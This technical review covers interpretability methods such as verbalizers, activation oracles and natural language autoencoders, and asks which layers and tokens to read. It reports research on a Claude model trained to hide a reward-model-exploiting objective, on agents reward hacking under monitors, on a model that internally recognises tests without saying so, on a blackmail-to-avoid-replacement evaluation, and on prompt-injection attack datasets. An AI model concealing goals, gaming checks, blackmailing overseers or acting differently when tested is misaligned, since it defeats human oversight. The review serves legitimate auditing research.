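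Over 1,024 captions, averaging over all the generated tokens gave an alignment of 0.411, while the best single token position gave 0.291. This comparison favors the single token, because its position was chosen after the results were known. Taking the maximum of each vector entry across tokens gave 0.351, and weighting the tokens by attention gave 0.293.

One test checked whether the language model's nearest neighbour for each caption matched the vision model's. They matched 5.2% of the time using the mean over tokens, 2.2% using the caption's last token, and 0.8% using the last generated token. The last generated token probably does so badly because it falls at an arbitrary point in the text, where generation stopped after 128 tokens.

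Averaging many noisy vectors could raise the alignment without combining different information. When Wang and colleagues tested this, adding random noise around the average lowered the alignment, and shuffling the pairs of captions and pictures removed the benefit of averaging. They also split each generated text into thirds and found that some mixture of the three did better than any one of them. The same held both when they compared reasoning about maths and science questions with model solutions and when they compared descriptions of proteins with the proteins' structures. This is good evidence that different parts of a generated text carry complementary information.

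Averaging over the prompt tokens did not help, as their mean reached only 0.184, about the same as the best single tokens near the prompt's end. Causal masking probably explains much of the difference, because early prompt tokens cannot attend to most of the caption and so dilute the average, whereas every generated token can attend to all of it. Getting the benefit of averaging therefore requires the model to generate text first, which takes far longer than processing the prompt once.

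These results concern how a large set of texts relate to one another. They don't show that the mean is best for detecting one particular property, and a mean over 128 tokens would still dilute the signal from a single unusual token. The mean's advantage may also come partly from reading the final layer, where much of each vector relates to the next word. Averaging would cancel many of the differences between tokens and leave what they have in common.

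### When the last token is enough

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the last token with the maximum on two properties, whether an answer to a question is true and whether a Yelp review is positive. The last token did better on both in all three models. In the truthfulness task, the text ends with the answer, so the last token is at or near the exact answer tokens that Orgad and colleagues found work best.

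However, Sadeghi and Becker trained their probes on last-token activations, and such probes may give unreliable scores at other tokens. Their result is therefore good evidence against applying a last-token probe to every token and taking the highest score, but weaker evidence against doing the same with a probe trained on every token.

Other comparisons are close or mixed. *Follow the Features* (2026) chooses a model's training examples using the model's internal features. Choosing by the last token led to a slightly higher combined benchmark score than choosing by the mean (4.2% compared with 3.7%). *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looks for environmental, social and governance topics in text. The last token worked best for environmental topics and the maximum for the other two, even though the three tasks are similar. Small differences like these are hard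 to predict, so it makes sense to compare several kinds of pooling on held-out examples.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and likewise found that the best choice depends on the behaviour and the data. To detect high-stakes situations, they included all the words of a conversation in the pooling, since any speaker can raise the stakes. To detect sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, they included only the model's reply.

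Leaving tokens out can matter as much as the pooling formula. In the high-stakes training data, template tokens made up 53% of each example and were the same in both classes. If they carried no signal, including them would cut the difference between the two class means by more than half. To study deception, Bajwa and Poesio gave the model the same true statement under a system prompt that called it either honest or deceptive, and pooled only the statement's 7 tokens out of 56. If they had included the system prompt, the probe could have scored perfectly just by detecting the word "deceptive".

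## Which layer should a method that explains activations in words read?

A linear probe has a few thousand parameters, so a researcher can train one at every layer and keep the best. A verbalizer is a whole language model, and training one for a single layer can take days on costly hardware. Researchers therefore usually choose the layer in advance, mostly between the middle of the model and three quarters of the way through. In the best-documented case, changing the layer within roughly this range changed what an auditor could learn about a model.

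### How a verbalizer receives an activation

Most verbalizers work in the same four steps:

1. Run the model under study (the target) on a text and store the activation h(l,t).
2. Rescale the vector, because activations at different depths differ in length.
3. Write a prompt for the verbalizer that contains a placeholder token, and insert the rescaled vector at that token.
4. Let the verbalizer generate text. Every later position can attend to the inserted vector.

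Such a method reads a vector from one layer of the target model and inserts it at a layer of the verbalizer. *Patchscopes* (2024), which sets out a general scheme for these methods, treats the two layers as separate settings. If the verbalizer is a copy of the target and the vector goes in at the last layer, only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain, and the result is the logit lens. If the vector goes in at the first layer, it passes through the whole model. The verbalizer then has the most layers for turning the vector into sentences, but also the most opportunity to add knowledge that the vector doesn't contain.

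Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes on the two-step questions. Patchscopes and SelfIE, a similar method, use the target model itself as the verbalizer, so a researcher can try any layer without training. But a model's early layers have never processed a vector from its middle layers, and Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) argue in *LatentQA* that this mismatch often makes the untrained methods brittle.

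Pan and colleagues train the verbalizer to handle it. For example, they tell the target to be a pirate and record its activations while it processes an ordinary question about the colour of the sky. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target, receives these activations and learns to answer "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate". Pan and colleagues often leave out the activations from the instruction's tokens so that the verbalizer can't copy the answer from them.

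In one test, a hidden prompt told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to pretend to be a famous person, and the verbalizer had to identify the person from activations at the user's messages. The verbalizer beat SelfIE by 76 and 77 percentage points on two lists of 25 people. Its training data included thousands of other personas, so the task suited it, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

After trying various settings, Pan and colleagues chose to read activations from layer 15 of 32 and insert them at layer 0 of the verbalizer. They reason that the middle layers contain the richest meaning and that inserting at layer 0 leaves the verbalizer the most layers to process the activations.

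Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this approach to a wider range of training tasks, including classification and predicting the text around an activation. An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions, such as what secret word a model is hiding. The original oracles received activations from 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the target, chosen at random during training. They add the activation to the placeholder's vector e after the second block:

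new vector = e + ‖e‖ · h(l,t) / ‖h(l,t)‖

The inserted part therefore has the same length as e, whichever layer it comes from.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tested several changes to this recipe on their own benchmark, where the original scored 0.244 above chance. In their comparison of layers, layer 22, at 62% depth, scored highest, 0.025 above layer 18. Feeding in layers 21 to 25 together raised the score by 0.05, with the largest improvement on tasks that ask how a fine-tuned model differs from the original. By their own numbers, the move to layer 22 accounts for at most half of that gain, although they write that a single layer at about 65% depth provides most of it. Better training questions raised the score by 0.066, more than either change of layer.

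| Method | Layer read | Where the vector goes in |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | any | any layer |
| LatentQA | 15 of 32 | layer 0 |
| Original activation oracles | 25%, 50% or 75% depth | added after the second block |
| Revised activation oracles | 21 to 25 together, about 60–70% depth | added after the second block |
| Natural language autoencoders | usually about two thirds | in place of an input embedding |

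### How natural language autoencoders work

An activation oracle can only learn from questions whose answers its trainers know. A natural language autoencoder avoids this limit by checking each description against the activation itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation h to length 1. If z is the verbalizer's description and R(z) is the reconstructor's vector, training minimizes:

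loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one it has to reconstruct, so the choice of layer also determines its size. For Llama-3.3-70B, the released verbalizer has 71 billion parameters and the reconstructor has 47 billion. The reconstructor produces its vector by applying a learned linear map and a constant to the activation at the last token of its prompt.

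The verbalizer's prompt asks for four or five short passages that describe the vector. Before inserting the activation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale it up to a length well above that of a normal embedding. They found that a good rule of thumb is the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer being read. They suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early blocks nearly unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it. This is plausible because blocks normalise their input, so the size of what they add depends little on the vector's length. For example, adding a vector of length 5 barely changes the direction of a vector of length 100, but it can completely change the direction of a vector of length 5.

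Bauer and colleagues, however, found that every oracle they trained on Qwen3-8B by replacing the embedding did much worse than those that added the vector after the second block, though they ran no formal comparison. They think the first block changes the coordinates of the residual stream much more than later blocks do, so a middle-layer vector fits better when added after that block.

The first of two training stages is supervised and uses the summaries of truncated snippets described earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 writes each summary as a list of the features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The reconstructor learns the reverse task, from summary to activation. Without this stage, some runs began to produce garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

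The second stage is reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. Training rewards the verbalizer for a small reconstruction error and penalises it for drifting too far from its supervised starting point. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes descriptions more likely when they score above the average for the same activation. The reconstructor keeps learning to predict the activations from the new descriptions.

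Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The supervised stage usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. Independent training gives similar results. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by ceselder, reports a rise from 0.53 to about 0.78 at layer 42.

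Training an autoencoder at several layers and keeping the one with the highest FVE doesn't guarantee useful descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that an autoencoder initially trained on implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A layer might also score well because its main content, such as the next token, is easy to put into words, even if an auditor has no use for it.

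### The released layers

kitft, in *NLA Models*, a collection on Hugging Face, lists the released autoencoders with one layer for each of four open models.

| Model | Layer | Number of blocks | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 28 | 71% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32 | 48 | 67% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41 | 62 | 66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53 | 80 | 66% |

The three Claude autoencoders in the main evaluations also read a layer two thirds of the way through. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach (2026) explains this depth by saying that activations there already carry meaning but have not yet aligned with the unembedding. This fits the evidence from the Jacobian lens, but it is a commentator's explanation, not a test result.

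Anyone who uses these models should check how their layers are numbered. The Qwen verbalizer, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, reads the output of "block 20", according to its documentation. Dubach reports that the reconstructor keeps 21 layers, which suggests that the count starts from zero. Block 20 would then be the twenty-first block, at 75% depth, and its output would be at index 21 in Hugging Face's list of hidden states.

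### The audit of a model with a hidden objective

The clearest evidence that the layer matters comes from an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was deliberately given the objective of doing whatever it predicts a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a network that scores replies during training in place of human judges.

To plant the objective, researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was. To pass the audit, an investigator has to show that the model knows these habits exploit documented biases of reward models, so listing the habits isn't enough.

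Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder for a layer just before the model's midpoint. They applied it to nine prompts, reading the activation at the template token that marks the start of the model's turn. Some prompts were generic ("What is your hidden goal?"), and others were designed to trigger a bias, such as a request for an omelette recipe. As training progressed, the descriptions increasingly mentioned reward models and their biases, and some named the Oxford study.

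By contrast, autoencoders for a layer two thirds of the way through the model produced descriptions that often mentioned specific biases but never the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. An auditor who read only this layer might learn that the model tends to put chocolate in recipes without learning why.

One plausible interpretation is that the model first represents that a reward-model bias applies, and later layers then represent what specifically to write. This would resemble the spider question, where the animal becomes readable before the number of legs. But the comparison doesn't test this order, and the concept could be missing from the later descriptions for other reasons.

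The information may still be present at the later layer but account for so little of the variance that training doesn't reward the verbalizer for mentioning it. Lindsey and colleagues provide some evidence against this, since they used an independent method and found features for reward-model biases near the midpoint but not at later layers. However, their method also trains a network to reconstruct the model's internal vectors, so both methods could miss information that contributes little to reconstruction.

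Chance is another possible explanation, since a single autoencoder's output can vary a lot during training. About halfway through training, mentions of reward models spiked in the midpoint autoencoder's output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't explain why. Training several autoencoders at each of several depths would be a fairer test.

The midpoint autoencoder might also have mentioned the Oxford study from its own memory, because it started as a copy of the audited model and so had learned the invented documents. But the later autoencoders didn't mention reward models. If they started from the same model, they had the same memory, so something about the midpoint activations was probably needed to prompt the mention.

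Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, read the descriptions across the reply, and found the habit labelled as a known reward-model bias. Dubach reports that, with no access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents without it. Agents that could search the pretraining documents did well without the autoencoder, because a search for "reward model" quickly found the fictitious study.

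Reading the right layer wasn't enough on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder at the same layer and on similarly generic text. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few features from a large learned list. This one gave the agent features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias, and it didn't reliably improve the success rate.

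The audit is less informative about how to choose a layer in practice, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already knew where to look from the work of Lindsey and colleagues. Dubach writes that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried the layer two thirds of the way through the model, then moved to the midpoint when the explanations missed the central concept. Someone auditing a new model usually has no such guide and wouldn't know that the explanations from the first layer they tried had missed anything.

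A smaller experiment suggests that the layer also matters for changing a model's behaviour. For the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description at the line break to be about a mouse. They then replaced the original activation with the vector that the reconstructor produced from the edited text. Haiku 3.5 consistently ended the couplet with "mouse" when the autoencoder was at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The same replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, whose autoencoder had not been placed to match the planning.

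A gentler method, which adds the difference between the edited and original reconstructions, did change the rhyme in Opus 4.6 about half the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the wrong layer may explain the weaker result, but a plan spread over several tokens or an inaccurate reconstruction could also explain it. The two models also differ in many other ways.

### What a verbalizer would probably describe at the final layer

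None of the verbalizers described so far is designed to read only the output of the last block, so we have to infer what one would describe there, based on how training works and what other methods find at that layer.

An autoencoder's training rewards descriptions that help to reconstruct the vector, so the verbalizer should mostly describe whatever makes activations at its layer differ from one another. At the final layer, the next token probably accounts for much of that difference, so a verbalizer there should describe the likely next words and their grammatical role. When Claude copied the sentence about the crooked painting while thinking of citrus fruits, such a verbalizer would probably have described the word fragment "edly" and not mentioned the fruits.

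The verbalizer would probably still mention the topic of the text, because the final vector can contain information about more than the next token, as the probes on the image questions showed. The supervised stage also trains it to write about genre and context, whichever layer it reads.

But the method could also infer the topic from the prediction alone. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' training examples, a text about Korean history breaks off partway through the name "Joseon". A knowledgeable language model could write about Korean dynasties given only a vector that strongly predicts the rest of that name. A fluent description of the context would therefore be weak evidence that the final vector represents that context separately from the next token.

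If a researcher mainly wants to know what the model will output next, the unembedding gives the exact next-token probabilities with almost no compute. A final-layer verbalizer would be worth training only if it provided information beyond those probabilities. The reconstructor would also need all of the target model's layers instead of two thirds of them.

The closest direct comparison is in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which tests a verbalizer on layers 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 and 33 of Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 blocks. The verbalizer learned to produce text from all six, and the middle-to-late layers generally gave better results than the early ones. Layer 27 (75% depth) scored highest on two measures of how closely the generated text matches a reference answer. Its lead over layer 33 (92% depth) fits the expectation that readings get worse close to the output. But the test doesn't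 include the last block, and overlap with a reference answer is weak evidence that a verbalizer can find a hidden goal or an unspoken step.

The peak at 75% is later than the 62% that Bauer and colleagues found for oracles and the 47% that Pan and colleagues chose. Their models, training tasks and scores all differ, so these results suggest a range of layers to try more than they suggest a trend. The comparison in the hidden-objective audit is only indirect evidence about the final layer, because a layer two thirds of the way through the model is still far from the output.

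### One layer or several

The main argument for reading only one layer is that training an autoencoder for each layer takes a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, for the reinforcement learning stage on Gemma-3-27B. At that rate, separate autoencoders for all 62 layers would take nearly 36,000 processor-hours, though the total would be somewhat lower because earlier layers need smaller reconstructors. Training two autoencoders would take only twice as much compute as training one.

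Reading activations also takes a lot of compute, because the method generates about 500 tokens per activation. Reading every position in a 200-token prompt takes about 100,000 generated tokens at one layer and 6.2 million at all 62.

An auditor can at least reuse a verbalizer trained for one layer across many fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Torrielli and colleagues note that training a new one for each version would take more resources than the audit itself. In their tests on the secret-word models, the original verbalizers could still name the hidden words without retraining. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, likewise found that autoencoders largely carry over to fine-tuned versions of four models from three families.

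A method that reads several layers may catch information that it would miss at any single layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder on the activations of every layer and found that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that this layer differed between tokens. They had expected features to stay active once they appeared, since the residual stream carries information forward. If the underlying information is equally short-lived, a method that reads one fixed layer will miss some of it. But the model may keep the information in a form that activates a different feature in the next layer.

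*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tests an autoencoder trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B on activations from other layers, without retraining it. For six models that each hide a secret word, the autoencoder's descriptions revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. When the experimenters added a vector for a concept at layer 12, the autoencoder also named the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

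This is an easy way to try other layers, and it works because neighbouring layers use similar coordinates. However, a poor description from an unfamiliar layer is weak evidence about what the vector represents, since the verbalizer may not be able to interpret it. The six models were also chosen because the early layer did better, so they don't show how often it would.

Reading many layers separately raises the chance of a false hit, just as reading many tokens does. If a verbalizer wrongly mentions a concept 2% of the time at each layer, and the errors are independent, it has a 43% chance of doing so at least once across 28 layers. A mention at one of 28 layers is therefore much weaker evidence than a mention at a single layer chosen in advance.

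A verbalizer can also read several layers at once. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* trains one that takes layers 8 to 35 as a sequence of 28 vectors and writes a single description. It was better than the single-layer version at finding the injected concepts and the words hidden by the six models, and about as good or better on the other tests. The gain on injected concepts is unsurprising, because the input includes the layer where the experimenters injected them.

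Reading several layers adds little computation for a single token, since the verbalizer still writes only one description. But reading 50 tokens at five layers produces 250 vectors instead of 50, and Bauer and colleagues warn that the longer input can slow down training.

In this version, the reconstructor still recovers only layer 24, because adding more layers to its task brought no clear benefit. The verbalizer can read the early layers, but training rewards it for mentioning their contents only if that helps reconstruct layer 24. It could therefore still omit an early step that leaves no trace in layer 24.

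A combined description is also harder to interpret. If a description from layer 24 mentions a reward model, a researcher knows which activation to change to test whether the model uses the idea. When the description covers 28 layers, the idea could have come from any of them, or the verbalizer could have put it together from several. Separate readings at two or three depths show which layer each idea was read from and can show the order in which ideas appear, as long as each reading is reliable enough to compare.

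For now, few outside researchers can make such comparisons, because the autoencoders released for the four open models cover only one layer each. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post from the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) invite others to contribute autoencoders, partly so that researchers can compare layers.

If only one verbalizer can be trained, a layer between 60% and 75% of the way through the model is a reasonable default for general use. An auditor who already suspects a particular concept can first train probes at every layer, which takes little compute, to find where the concept is easiest to read, and then train a verbalizer there. If the auditor has no particular concept in mind, it makes sense to add a verbalizer at a second depth. In the hidden-objective audit, reading one layer just before the midpoint and another two thirds of the way through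 would have revealed both the model's specific habits and the idea that connected them.

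## Which tokens are worth explaining when only a few can be?

Describing every token of a long transcript takes a lot of computation, even at a single layer. Torrielli and colleagues report that the verbalizers of the four open models generate an average of 130 tokens per description, fewer than the 500 or so mentioned earlier. At those rates, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating between 1.3 and 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, which are common in audits.

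Most researchers have therefore picked a few tokens by a simple rule, such as taking the last token before an answer, evenly spaced tokens or a random sample. Each rule can miss the tokens that matter.

### The last token before an answer

Torrielli and colleagues point to a test of whether a verbalizer can reveal reasoning that a model doesn't write down. The test read only the last position before the answer. It used about 900 mathematics competition problems for school pupils and the released verbalizers for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The models had to answer immediately, so any reasoning had to take place in the activations.

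Some descriptions contained parts of a solution. When Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the description included the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. But the steps rarely formed a coherent argument, and the descriptions almost never explained a wrong answer.

In one apparent exception, Gemma was asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561, and the description mentioned Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561. Editing the description and steering the model towards the edited version corrected the answer. Across 65 promising cases, however, such edits corrected 11 answers, while edits taken from a different problem corrected 10. Almost any disturbance seems to work about as well, so the corrections are poor evidence that the descriptions had identified the mistakes.

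The reconstructions were also too inaccurate to show that the descriptions captured the details of the reasoning. For Qwen, most reconstructions were further from the real activation than the average activation over the problems was. A simple correction removed part of this error, which was a constant bias. Even so, the verbalizer may have guessed the problem and the likely answer from the activation and then filled in plausible steps between them.

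The layer may have been part of the difficulty. At Gemma's last layer, a probe predicted the first token of the model's answer about 80% of the time. At the layer the verbalizer reads, a probe did no better than always guessing "1", which is right 35% of the time. These probes had little training data, but they suggest that the model may not yet have computed its answer at that layer.

### Eight evenly spaced tokens

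An agent's transcript from a long task has no single answer, so there is no token just before the answer to read. In *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs*, Bowkis and Africa (2026) therefore spread their readings evenly across the transcript. They studied reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on its work without doing the task. For example, if a test only checks for a file with two particular strings, the agent may write that file and nothing else.

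Bowkis and Africa had a second model, the monitor, read the agent's transcript and judge whether the agent had cheated. They took the monitor's activations at eight equally spaced tokens, had a verbalizer describe them, and trained a word-counting classifier to detect cheating from the descriptions. The classifier did better than the monitor's own verdict on one dataset, MALT, but not on the other two, TRACE and Terminal-Wrench.

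This may be because, at a typical token, the verbalizer mostly describes what kind of text is nearby. For one Terminal-Wrench task, it described a run that cheated and an honest run in almost the same way, as formatted command-line output.

An even grid is also likely to miss a short passage. Eight evenly spaced tokens are 12.5% of the transcript apart, so if the cheating takes up 2% of the transcript, a grid with a random starting point lands on it only 16% of the time. Later tokens can attend to the passage, but their descriptions may still be about something else.

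Bowkis and Africa also tried choosing tokens by how much attention the model paid to them, which didn't help. They got better results by asking the monitor a question such as "Did the agent reward-hack?" and reading the activation at its yes-or-no answer. Descriptions of that activation were about as informative as those from eight evenly spaced tokens on MALT, and more informative on the other two datasets. The question probably makes the model gather the relevant information at one token, much as the learned vector does in speculative probing.

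A question can also change what the model represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model may combine clues from the whole context to answer, even if it hadn't combined them before. This matters to someone who wants to know what the model had noticed at the time, though not to someone who only wants to catch cheating. A probe on the monitor's response to the question also did better overall than the descriptions, so a probe is probably the better tool for a researcher who already knows the question and has labelled examples.

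### Fifty random tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a larger sample to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 internally represents that it is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and a grader checked each token's description for signs of this awareness. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did.

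By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test. For comparison, 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work (4%) counted as showing awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The 4% estimate comes from only 50 transcripts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, and a rate slightly above 5% on an evaluation isn't clearly different from ordinary use. False alarms also add up over the 50 descriptions in each transcript, as they do over many tokens or layers. If the grader wrongly flags one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts will count as aware by mistake.

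Better evidence comes from experiments that made the situation seem more or less like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations, which raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, while subtracting the vector lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although some differences were within the noise. The measure therefore seems useful for comparing conditions, but it doesn't give the probability that the model believes it is in a test.

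One evaluation checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer who is about to replace it, after it learns that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test in a larger share of transcripts than the descriptions flagged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this partly to sampling, because the response runs to thousands of tokens and the remark takes up only a small part of it. If the remark is 40 tokens out of 4,000, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 40% chance of including any of it.

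But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because the descriptions didn't mention a test even at tokens right next to the remark. A larger sample would still have missed some of these cases.

### Describing every token

To find out which tokens were worth reading, Torrielli and colleagues ran the released verbalizers on every token of their transcripts, including the template tokens. This produced 4,705,657 descriptions, totaling roughly 610 million generated tokens. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read each description without seeing the transcript and answered a yes-or-no question about the threat under investigation. A description counted as relevant if the answer was "yes".

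The transcripts come from four datasets:

- OpenPromptInjection contains prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model has to process, such as a film review.
- Tensor Trust contains attacks written by people against a model that has to protect an access code.
- Liars' Bench contains honest and lying replies written by the model under study.
- The last dataset consists of conversations with the models that hide a secret word.

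Liars' Bench covers only Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, while the others cover all four models, so there are 14 combinations of model and dataset.

In OpenPromptInjection, tokens inside the attacker's instruction produced a relevant description 13 to 66 times as often as other tokens in the same user message, depending on the model.

Torrielli and colleagues then tested thirteen signals that might predict which tokens are worth describing. All thirteen come from a single run of the model, before the verbalizer writes anything. Four use the model's predictions, such as how improbable the actual token was. Four use attention, such as how much the heads in a layer differ in where they attend. Five use the activations, such as the vector's length or how much it changed since the previous token.

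As a baseline, they trained a regression that uses only the structure of the chat, including how far into the transcript a token is, whether it is the first token, and whether it belongs to the system message, the user's message, the reply or the template. The table shows how well each approach ranks relevant tokens above irrelevant ones, with one range per dataset because the models differ.

| Dataset | Tokens with a relevant description | Best single signal (AUC) | Chat structure (AUC) |
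|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 13–25% | 0.635–0.761 | 0.759–0.819 |
| Tensor Trust | 68–86% | 0.639–0.719 | 0.649–0.738 |
| Liars' Bench | 1–2% | 0.682–0.717 | 0.915–0.943 |
| Secret-word models | 16–30% | 0.651–0.796 | 0.831–0.904 |

Chat structure beat the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations. Both exceptions are on Tensor Trust, the least informative dataset.

The signals are also hard to use because the right way to read them depends on the threat. An injected instruction is fluent, predictable text, so the relevant tokens tend to be those where the model's next-token predictions are more certain. In the secret-word models, the relevant tokens tend to be those where the predictions are less certain. An auditor who picks high-certainty tokens when the low-certainty ones are relevant, or the reverse, will do worse than someone who picks tokens at random.

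Torrielli and colleagues stress that an auditor can use chat structure to choose tokens without running the model. This saves little in practice, because the auditor has to run the model anyway to get the activations that the verbalizer describes. The more important advantage is that using chat structure leads to a better choice of tokens.

However, the comparison gives structure an advantage, because the regression was trained on labelled descriptions of other transcripts in the same dataset, and each dataset puts the threat in a fixed part of the conversation. In OpenPromptInjection, for example, the attacker's text follows the ordinary data. For the signals, labels only determined whether high or low values were better. If real attackers put their instructions in less predictable places, a ranking based on structure would probably do worse.

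### Tokens with nearly the same activation in every text

A signal can rank tokens well on average and still put a useless one first. In the secret-word models based on Qwen2.5-7B, the best signal was the share of an activation's squared length from a few unusually large entries. Its AUC of 0.796 was the highest of any single signal in the study, but explaining the token it ranked first never produced a relevant description in any transcript. The best signal failed in the same way in 7 of the 10 combinations outside Tensor Trust.

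AUC hides this problem because it counts all pairs of relevant and irrelevant tokens equally. Suppose a transcript has 20 relevant tokens and 80 irrelevant ones, and a signal orders them perfectly except for one irrelevant token at the top. Only 20 of the 1,600 pairs are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.9875. But an auditor who can get only one description would get nothing useful, because it would describe the irrelevant token.

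In five of the seven failures, the top-ranked token had massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes these as a very small number of entries in a model's activations that can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In Llama 2 7B, they occur in two fixed entries of the vector, and only at the first token of a text and the first full stop or line break. Their values stay largely the same whatever the text is about.

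*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise and disappear. One or two early blocks add them, and they persist through most of the model because later blocks add comparatively little to those entries. A few blocks near the end then cancel them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen2.5-7B, the original values appear in the fourth and fifth of 28 blocks and disappear in the last two. The released verbalizer reads a layer well inside this range, whereas the final layer would be mostly free of them.

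Normalisation makes the large values dominate the vector. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries of about 1, and two of them rise to 1,000. The root mean square rises from 1 to about 22, so after RMSNorm the ordinary entries shrink to about 0.045 while the two large ones are about 45. Those two account for 99.8% of the squared length, which leaves 0.2% for everything specific to the text. A verbalizer also receives a rescaled vector, so its input at such a token is almost the same for every transcript.

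These tokens often become attention sinks, which many heads give a large share of their attention whether or not the tokens are relevant. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), the sink tokens contribute a nearly constant term to the result of attention. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that massive activations emerge at a single layer and that attention sinks appear in the next layer.

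Heavy attention to a token is therefore weak evidence that it contains anything worth describing. This may be one reason choosing tokens by attention didn't help Bowkis and Africa.

The signals that failed almost have to select these tokens. The share of an activation's squared length that comes from a few large entries is highest where massive activations occur. On Liars' Bench, the best signal was low disagreement between attention heads, and disagreement is lowest at the first token, where every head can attend only to that token. Because of causal masking, the first token's activation also can't reflect anything later in the transcript, such as an attack or a lie.

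Combining two signals often moved another token into first place. In the secret-word models based on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, the share of transcripts in which the top-ranked token gave a relevant description rose from zero to between 59% and 77%. For those based on Gemma-3-12B, it rose only to 1%. Excluding the first token and any other token with massive activations before ranking the rest would probably be simpler. The regression on chat structure can learn to avoid the first token because one of its inputs marks that token.

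Some punctuation is worth explaining, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, and then a user message that asked for an odd one. The bracket that closed the reward instruction strongly encoded the reward. They edited the description of the bracket's activation to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered the model accordingly. The model then gave odd numbers more often.

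Future models may not have such tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that changes to the architecture and training can suppress massive activations or attention sinks without making the model worse at predicting text, so it is worth checking each new model for these tokens before deciding which to skip.

### What 5% of the tokens can reveal

Choosing tokens by chat structure also worked best with few descriptions. With eight descriptions per transcript, 49% of the tokens chosen this way gave relevant descriptions, averaged over the ten combinations outside Tensor Trust. The best pair of signals reached 39% and random choice 19%.

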